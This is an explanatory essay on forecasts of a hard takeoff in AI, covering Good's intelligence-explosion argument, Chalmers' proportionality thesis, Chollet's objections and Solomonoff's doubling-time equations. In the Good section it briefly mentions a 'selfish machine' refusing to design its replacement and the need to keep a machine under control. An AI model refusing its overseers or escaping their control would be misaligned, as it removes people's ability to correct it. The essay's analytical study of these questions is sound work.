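# Hard takeoff: early forecasts of rapid self-improvement in AI

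## What hard takeoff means

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond any human within days, or at most months, with little or no warning. The usual explanation is a feedback loop. Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI good enough at that work could help build a better AI, which could then help build an even better one. The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1965, and computer scientists, economists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about how fast the process would be. In a soft takeoff, the same change takes years or decades, with intermediate stages that people can see and respond to.

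### Timeline and takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It begins where a timeline ends, since a timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. *AI Timelines*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, where much of this discussion takes place, also separates the two at that point.

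The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil roughly agreed on when the change would begin but disagreed on how long it would take. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, which requires an AI to converse by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. His book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) spreads what follows over about fifteen years, with people starting to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s and extending their minds millions of times over by 2045. Vinge (2005), in a conference talk, thought it plausible, even likely, that the whole change would happen very quickly, perhaps in about four days.

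Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, contrasts fast and slow takeoff by holding the date fixed. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. People who agree on the date can still give different answers. On the fast view, AI first spends some months improving AI software, while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting system then needs only months, weeks or days for inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop gets going only once machines can also do the physical work of making chips and running factories. The signs come earlier, and the transformation takes a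 few years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI is an extinction risk hold a third view, on which automated science helps modestly, or just enough to stop progress from stagnating, and there is no takeoff.

A long timeline can also go with a short takeoff. The standard example is the view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Reducing Suffering's *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* summarises it as saying that human-level AI might take up to a century, and that superhuman AI would probably follow soon after. The same page reports an older survey that asked experts about takeoff separately. The median estimate was a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and a 75 percent chance that they would do so within thirty years. A hard takeoff would take well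 under two years, so the median respondent gave it at most a 10 percent chance.

When takeoff begins and how fast it goes are separate questions, but the answers may be linked. Writing as chief executive of OpenAI in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman set them out as a two-by-two matrix and added that a short timeline seemed more likely to bring a slow takeoff. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes the related argument that smooth progress may well reach its end sooner, because useful AI developed along the way helps build more AI. Cotra notes what looks like the opposite pattern, that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect the first milestone later. Both can be right, because the “Slow” takeoff post compares two routes through the same problem, while Cotra compares people who disagree about how difficult the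 problem is.

### How long, how much warning, and where

Vinge distinguished hard from soft takeoffs roughly by how long the transition takes. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors, or with only the kind that precede an avalanche or an earthquake. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue about exactly when it began and ended.

Other writers set different time limits. LessWrong's definition counts anything from minutes to months as hard, and years or decades as soft. Bostrom's three classes, as summarized in Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), are fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A three-month takeoff would therefore be hard by LessWrong's definition, moderate by Bostrom's, and more than twenty times as long as Vinge's hundred hours. The looser limit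 of days or at most months is more useful, because the idea doesn't depend on an exact number of hours.

Vinge's definition combines two claims, one about duration and one about warning. The term "foom", a near-synonym for hard takeoff that people associate with a debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, added a third claim, that one AI in one place outruns the rest of the world. So "hard takeoff" can mean that the change is short, that nobody sees it coming, or that it happens inside a single project, and writers often switch between these meanings as if each implied the others.

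A takeoff's duration, its smoothness and the warning it gives don't have to go together. If AI did a visibly larger share of all research every year for a decade, and then went from human level to superintelligence in six weeks, the takeoff would be short, but almost everyone would have had notice. If a secret military programme needed four years for the same stretch, the takeoff would be slow, and outsiders would still have no warning. A smooth takeoff can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. People had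 called this sort of forecast "slow takeoff", which is misleading. The label also misleads when applied to the views of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defines slow takeoff by successive doublings of world output but still expects growth to become extremely fast.

The speed of a takeoff is also separate from whether one project pulls far ahead. Hanson predicted in 2008 that machine intelligence could cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month (Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*), but he expected the growth to be spread across the economy, with no project far ahead of the rest. A project can also gain a large lead gradually, with no dramatic change in any single month. If one laboratory's systems improve by 60 percent a year and everyone else's by 30 percent, that laboratory is about eight times ahead after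 ten years.

Takeoffs can differ in how much warning they give and how many places they start in. If someone published a short algorithm that turned ordinary data centres into human-level researchers, a takeoff would begin unexpectedly in many places at once. A takeoff from a single national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, watched by every rival government, would be concentrated and widely expected.

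An argument for one of the three claims therefore only weakly supports the other two. For example, a record of steady, predictable AI progress is decent evidence that there will be some warning, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the last stretch will take, and almost none about how many projects will be in it.

### Self-improvement and explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building AI. People use the phrase for quite different amounts of help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI can design its own successor without people, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories starts to compound. Cunningham, who collects both definitions, also quotes Clark and Marina Favaro as writing in June 2026 that the full version had not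 arrived and was not inevitable. The engineer Eric Drexler treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. Drexler's scale runs from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself, with hardly any outside help. On that scale, the world has been improving itself recursively since people began using tools to make tools.

"Seed AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand, rewrite and repeatedly improve its own program. In the passage that Cunningham quotes, Yudkowsky expects true recursive self-improvement only after the AI has general intelligence and a good understanding of its own design. A company that uses its AI to write the training code for its next model has some recursive self-improvement, but it does not have a seed AI. This distinction matters for reading the early forecasts because several of them describe one program editing itself,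 rather than a company that employs thousands of people and uses a lot of electricity.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which progress keeps accelerating instead of fading out. Recursion alone doesn't guarantee this acceleration. Suppose an AI starts at 100 on some scale of ability, its first round of self-improvement adds 10 points, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the AI never gets past 120. If every round instead adds 10 percent of the AI's current level, the gains grow without limit, and after fifty rounds the AI is above 11,000. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that if people can, given enough time, build an AI that is their equal, then that AI can build its own equal too, but it doesn't follow that either can keep improving without bound.

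An intelligence explosion can be too slow to count as a hard takeoff. Its speed depends heavily on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. If each version is twice as capable as the last, ten generations multiply capability about a thousandfold. That takes ten weeks at one generation a week, but a decade at one a year, which is slow enough for the public to follow in the news. The early forecasts tend to focus more on whether each generation would improve on the last than on how long a generation would take, though the speed depends on both.

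AISafety.info, an introductory reference site, notes that a hard takeoff also does not require recursive self-improvement. It cites Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to link the two but now thinks that human engineers may improve AI in leaps large enough to cause a hard takeoff before AI starts improving itself recursively. Christiano calls an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts that takeoff will start gradually.

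### Where the clock starts

All of these definitions measure from "human-level" AI, but it is not clear that AI will reach that level at a single moment. Tobias Baumann, another of the writers in Barnett's catalogue, argues that AI will probably surpass people in some domains well before others. He proposes tracking the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI systems instead of waiting for a threshold. The record so far supports his view that abilities advance unevenly, and a system can be far above human level at one part of a job before it can do the whole job. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, describes systems that can often complete very large software projects if the results are easy to check and the work requires few new ideas. But the same post puts the chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028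 at slightly under 30 percent.

Whether a takeoff counts as hard can depend entirely on the starting point used to measure it. For example, a series of AI systems might pass the best programmers in January of year one, the best mathematicians in year two, the best laboratory scientists in year five and the best negotiators in March of year seven, then reach superintelligence that May. Measured from the programming milestone, the takeoff lasts more than six years and is soft, but the same takeoff lasts two months and is hard if measured from when AI matches people at everything.

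A takeoff looks shorter when it is measured from a later starting point, and some popular tests put that point very late. Kurzweil points out that a program that passes a strict Turing test would have to hide much of its ability, because instant answers to any mathematics problem would give it away. By then it would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. Cotra sees the opposite distortion among people with the very shortest timelines, who tend to have less powerful AI in mind. They measure from an earlier point, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

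In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. The 20 percent threshold replaces "human-level" as the starting point. One could in principle measure both thresholds, but this period is different from Bostrom's takeoff, which starts at about the point where Davidson's ends.

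Definitions of the endpoint also differ. The philosopher David Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Bostrom's takeoff ends with a system vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined. A system much better than the best human at every task might still meet neither definition, and a forecast of "six months to superintelligence" could be right on one definition and wrong by years on another.

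Good, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed the case for a hard takeoff between 1965 and 2014, with Hanson as its most persistent critic. Each proposed a mechanism, or in Hanson's case a rival one, specific enough to check against what AI has since done.

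## Good's argument of 1965: machines that design better machines

Good (1965) argued for an intelligence explosion in three sentences near the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper on how brains and machines might store meaning. He was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War.

Good had published a looser version of the argument in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The main problem, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton at a small further cost. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good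 expected progress to become "explosive" at that point, far faster than any science had ever seen, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. If a selfish machine refused to design its own replacement, people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### The argument and its conditions

The 1965 version drops the lizard and has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
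2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this proviso. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* both end their quotations just before it, which makes Good sound more confident about the outcome than he was. Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he also allows that it might make the human race redundant. He cited an estimate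 that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much (a "megakeynes"). He was unsure, however, whether that value would be positive or negative.

In 1962 Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in 1978. In 1965 he said only that one was more probable than not within the twentieth century. No such machine had been built by the end of the century.

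Good's picture of the machine has held up much better. He expected it to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, and to contain a very large artificial neural network. It would need to be very good at using ordinary language, so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. It would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had already pointed out that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. Today's language models are also large neural networks running on highly parallel chips, and developers train them first on ordinary text and then with reinforcement. The miniature radio transmitters that Good thought might connect the artificial neurons proved unnecessary. His predictions about the machine reflect well on his engineering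 judgement, but someone could accept them all and still reject the fourth step.

### What the argument leaves out

The machine in Good's definition already far surpasses the cleverest person, so his intelligence explosion starts with a superintelligence, roughly where a takeoff ends. A hard takeoff is about the stretch from human level to ultraintelligence, and the 1965 paper covers that only in a remark about money. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent at double the cost, but he gave no reason for the factor of two.

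The definition also compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of engineers build a machine like this, using decades of other people's work. A machine could outthink each of them and still design worse machines than all of them together. Good partly answered this in his 1962 essay, where he expected machines to exchange information so much faster than a human committee, which has to use speech, that a group of them could act as a single machine.

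Good also didn't estimate how long an ultraintelligent machine would take to design a better one. He wrote only that it "could" do so. Even exponential growth can be slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

The most serious gap in Good's argument is that he did not show that each step would be as easy as the one before. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the best hope for explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses, but he considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. In a note he also wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can, though he found other explanations more acceptable. But even without a ceiling,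 self-improvement can fizzle out if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the extra intelligence doesn't make up the difference.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that it starts closer to human level. He calls a system "AI+" if it is even slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it is a superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI+, that if there is AI+ there will be AI++, and therefore that there will be AI++. He adds the condition that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

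The step from AI+ to AI++ needs the most argument. A machine more intelligent than people should be able to design a better machine than people can. Since people designed this machine, it should be able to design one better than itself. This spells out the reasoning behind Good's third step, but it shows only that the next machine will be somewhat better, and even an endless series of improvements can add up to very little.

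Chalmers therefore needs an extra assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine's best design will be at least 10 percent better than the best human design, or at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times human level. The next machine will reach at least 1.331 times human level, and each later gain will also be at least 10 percent.

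Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The table shows both series, with human level as 1.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Every gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.72 | 1.21 |

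Only the steady series runs away. The halving series never reaches 1.22.

In one intermediate case, each gain is 5 percent smaller than the last (10 percent, then 9.5, then about 9). The series also levels off, but at about seven times human level, so a process that fades out could still leave people far behind. In another, the gains are 10 percent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that 10 percent, and so on. Intelligence then grows without limit, but takes about sixty billion billion generations to reach a hundred times human level. How quickly the gains shrink therefore matters more than whether growth has a limit. Even the steady series gives no dates, because its speed depends on how long each generation takes.

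Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle to do with intelligence itself. He replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. If anything, he thinks a 10 percent gain is likely to lead to a larger one. I think the example is weak evidence, because it assumes a scale on which Turing and an average person are close together, and no such scale exists for design ability.

 

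Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. That makes it easier to believe, but it doesn't show that the process would be fast. To get from "there will be AI++" to "there will be AI++ soon after", he adds the premise that the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

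Good and Chalmers both begin by treating intelligence as one quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this, since AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. Chalmers has a version of the argument that survives this objection, in which intelligence is replaced with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. If better programs are proportionately better at writing programs, programming ability will explode. Other abilities will grow with it only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, or with the ability to build systems that have them. An AI could therefore improve quickly at writing software but slowly at negotiation or laboratory work.

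AI researchers are divided on the general idea. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, and that answer has hardly changed since 2016. Five years is much longer than a hard takeoff would take, so the result doesn't support one.

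### Faster thinking and better thinking

Computers could also become much faster without becoming more intelligent. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the AI researcher Toby Walsh's point that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond human level an intelligence explosion. The ever-shorter doubling times that Solomonoff worked out in 1985 describe a speed explosion.

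Hutter imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra computing power goes into adding inhabitants, each is as intelligent as before, though the larger society may invent things faster. If it speeds up only one mind, that mind has longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, probably up to some limit that depends on how much information it has. Speed can therefore increase intelligence somewhat, and Hutter concedes that the boundary between the two is hard to draw.

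This distinction matters for a takeoff that lasts days. Factories have to make new chips, even if an AI designs them, so a takeoff that short would have to run mostly on computers that already exist. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, but if he is right, the shortest takeoffs could not happen.

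He also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, which nothing can beat. Chess has one too, though no computer could search the game to the end. Hutter's preferred measure, which averages performance over all the environments an agent might face, runs from zero to one, so intelligence can't grow without bound on that scale. A different scale can make it appear to. Let a chess program's score be *I*, with perfect play at 1, and measure its intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*) instead. As the score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the new measure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it continues to grow without bound while the program's play barely changes. Changing the scale can also make explosive growth look gradual. Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic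 one. A steep upward curve is therefore weak evidence of an explosion unless its units correspond to something that systems can do.

A limit on intelligence would rule out an explosion only if people were already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are, but he can't exclude the possibility.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's main claim is that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems as well as a brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. For Chollet, improving an AI's "brain" while its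 surroundings stay the same is like trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

One of his supporting arguments fails. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the estimated chance of another head is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), or about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule is no better than guessing on a fair coin, but it does well on coins with any bias, while a rule that always predicts 73 percent heads does well on only one kind. The theorem averages over worlds with no regularities, but the real world is full of them, and some methods can exploit far more of them than others.

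The point about surroundings is stronger. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience to become good at anything, but denies that it necessarily needs a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game, without studying human matches. This also counts against Hutter's doubts about fixed computing power. But Go has exact rules, and a program can play itself as fast as the computer allows, while an AI that needs the results of a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond to the treatment.

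Chollet also argues that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no individual, human or machine, could build something greater than itself. Good's argument is open to this objection because a machine that surpasses "any man" does not necessarily surpass a whole civilisation. Yudkowsky replies by citing a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He infers that people combine their intelligence inefficiently, so a machine may not need a thousand times one person's brainpower to beat a thousand people. This was only one match, though, and a chess move is much harder to divide among many people than an engineering project.

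Chollet's best evidence is the history of science. Science improves its own tools, so it is already a self-improving system, yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Vinding (2020) applies this to AI in *When Machines Improve Machines*, arguing that with a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon depend on hardware production and energy. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) compares discovery to the space shuttle Challenger, which had excellent engines but broke apart because of a small rubber seal.

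Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has advanced at a steady pace, and blames human institutions for it. Chollet also makes the wider claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy does, because people find ways around bottlenecks. This is a good reply to Chollet but a poor argument for a hard takeoff, since the world economy takes about fifteen years to double.

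The record of science is also harder to apply to AI than either of them allows. Research has become more expensive. Thorstad reports that the number of new American drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Progress continued because societies paid for more and more researchers. In an intelligence explosion, the research itself would supply the extra researchers, so the outcome depends on whether their number grows faster than the problems get harder.

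Yudkowsky guesses at how much bottlenecks would slow progress. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, he suggests that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. Making computers a thousand times faster, with researchers as they are now, would probably speed it up at most fivefold. Suppose that superintelligence is ten years of ordinary research beyond human-level AI. A fiftyfold speedup would shorten those ten years to about ten weeks, which is a hard takeoff, while a fivefold speedup would shorten them to two years.

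## Solomonoff's equations of 1985 and ever-shorter doubling times

Good did not say how fast an intelligence explosion would go. Twenty years later, Solomonoff (1985) quantified its speed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He argued that machines able to do computer science would make computing cheaper, so the same money would buy more of these machines. Each doubling would therefore come sooner than the last. This is called singular growth because, in the equations, it reaches infinity at a finite date.

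### Seven milestones

Solomonoff listed seven milestones, from the start of AI research to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community, and gave the intervals between them. A later transcriber of the essay worked out the calendar years in the table, counting the "few years" before Milestone E as ten.

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's interval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
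| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting, where modern AI research began | Already past | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 | 1986–2035 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991–2045 |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991–2045 |
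| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person, in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D | 2001–2055 |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2011–2065 |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | 2022–2076 |

Solomonoff considered Milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, the main bottleneck. Few people were working on such theories, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs filled with facts about a single field) was drawing graduate students away. Developers have since reached Milestone D without B. Today's language models can read almost any English text, and they learned how from examples. Solomonoff had thought learning essential here, because nobody could program in every shade of meaning by hand.

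Solomonoff counted all his later dates forward from milestone B, so they are a poor guide to when milestones E, F and G will arrive. The intervals after E don't depend on the date of B, and they are what matters for takeoff speed. He allowed about 21 years between E and G, which is a soft takeoff.

### The two equations

Solomonoff based his argument about what happens after Milestone E on prices. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and expected that price to halve roughly every four years. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into a second machine would cost very little, so an extra artificial researcher would cost about as much as its hardware.

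The model uses five symbols:

- *t* is the time in years from the starting point.
- *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It starts at 1, which stands for the human community alone.
- *x* is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- *R* is the yearly budget for AI computers, measured by what it would buy at the starting price. If *R* = 1, one year's spending buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. If *R* = 0.1, it buys a tenth of that.
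- *A* is a constant that sets how quickly research makes computing cheaper.

Solomonoff's equation for the growth of the community is

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

The community grows each year by whatever capacity the budget buys. His equation for the price of computing is

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The left side is the percentage rate at which the amount of computing a dollar buys grows, and Solomonoff made it proportional to the number of researchers. When *c* = 1, the doubling time must be the familiar four years, so *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. With twice as many researchers, the doubling time falls to two years.

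The two equations combine into one. The price equation can also take the form d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. Dividing this by d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* gives d*x*/d*c* = *Ac*/*R*. Since *x* = 1 when *c* = 1, it follows that *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*). Putting this back into the equation for the community gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The *c*² causes the infinity. If growth were proportional to *c*, every doubling would take the same time, as with money in a savings account. When growth is proportional to *c*², a community that is twice as large grows four times as fast but has only twice as much to add before its next doubling, so that doubling takes half as long. Because each doubling time is half the last, their sum is finite (for example, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on never gets past 16), and the community passes every finite size before a fixed date.

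Solomonoff printed times to infinity of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for *R* = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeats these figures. Integrating the equation gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so the printed times are five to seven weeks too long, but the error does not affect the argument.

Cutting the budget a hundredfold, from *R* = 1 to *R* = 0.01, makes the wait less than five times as long. While the community is still mostly human, ordinary progress makes computing ten times cheaper in about thirteen years, so waiting that long makes up for a budget ten times smaller.

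### How fast the equations run

Solomonoff thought *R* = 0.1 was a reasonable case. The equation then gives the following course.

| Community size (*c*) | Time since the start | Time left until infinity | Current doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.0 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 years | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 years | 14 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 years | 6 weeks | 15 days |
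| 1,000 | 11.0 years | 4 days | 35 hours |

The takeoff is soft for most of this time. The community takes more than five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold. But only about 14 months remain once it has grown tenfold, and about six weeks once it has grown a hundredfold. Someone who started paying attention at a hundredfold would see a hard takeoff, even though anyone watching from the beginning would have had a decade of warning.

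Solomonoff also estimated roughly when this would start. Ten thousand brain-sized machines, enough to match the human community, would have cost $100 billion in 1985. If prices kept halving, they would cost about $100 million forty years later, around 2025. A budget of $10 million a year would then make *R* = 0.1, and the infinity would follow around 2036. Sandberg takes the starting point to be Milestone E, which would shorten the path from E to G to about eleven years.

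This date depends on hardware prices alone. The equations apply only if someone has already written software that makes a brain-sized computer as good as a computer scientist, and Solomonoff allowed up to fifty years for the theory behind it. In a 2010 review of such forecasts, Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to dates.

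The budget has a large effect on whether the takeoff is hard. Suppose ten thousand machines cost $100 million, as in Solomonoff's example, but companies spend $10 billion a year on them instead of $10 million. Then *R* = 100, and the equation reaches infinity in a little over six months. Much of that speed comes from buying machines. Even if computing never got cheaper, companies would add about fifty human-sized communities in six months, if factories could make the hardware that fast.

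Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he saw the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" in those not yet discovered. He still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

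Sandberg defends using such models despite their infinities. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also have points where quantities become infinite, which physicists take as signs of where the theory stops applying. A growth model can likewise fit well for years and fail only near the end, but the last column of the table suggests that Solomonoff's model fails fairly early. When *c* = 100, computing per dollar has to double every 15 days. Engineers would have to design, make and install better chips in that time, then do it again even faster. If a new type of chip needs at least five months to go from design to use, the equations stop being realistic when the community has grown about tenfold.

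Solomonoff had two further doubts about his numbers. Brain-sized hardware might cost three to ten times more than he had guessed, but he might also have overestimated, by at least as much, how large a machine needed to be to match the whole community. People exchange ideas through speech, which is slow and leaves out much of what they know. The parts of one large machine could share everything, so he expected *n* times the computing power to produce much more than *n* times the science.

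### Yudkowsky's series of 1996

Yudkowsky gave a simpler version of the argument, without a budget or equations. In November 1996 he argued with Hanson on the mailing list of the Extropians, who advocated using technology to go beyond human limits. Yudkowsky had written that smarter beings can invent still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson objected that getting smarter might get harder, perhaps so quickly that each further step would take longer, even for smarter beings.

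In a message of 16 November headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that the argument needed only faster computers. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are programs running on computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. When the computers are twice as fast, two subjective years pass in one calendar year, so successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. These times add up to four years, after which computer power is infinite.

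Chalmers quotes the same series from a web essay Yudkowsky wrote that year, which gave 2021 as the date of the singularity. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends.

Hanson (1996) replied on 17 November, under the same heading, that computer power isn't the same as being smart, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

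Hanson's second point is the stronger one. Yudkowsky's series puts infinity four years away because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling needs 50 percent more thinking than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and infinity comes after eight years. If each needs twice as much, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, so every doubling still takes two years and there is no explosion. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 years and so on, and progress slows down. The same threshold of two applies in Solomonoff's equations.

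Yudkowsky argued that machines could improve faster than any task got harder. This holds only if designing faster computers doesn't itself get harder too quickly, an assumption Hanson had questioned. Economists now try to measure how quickly research gets harder.

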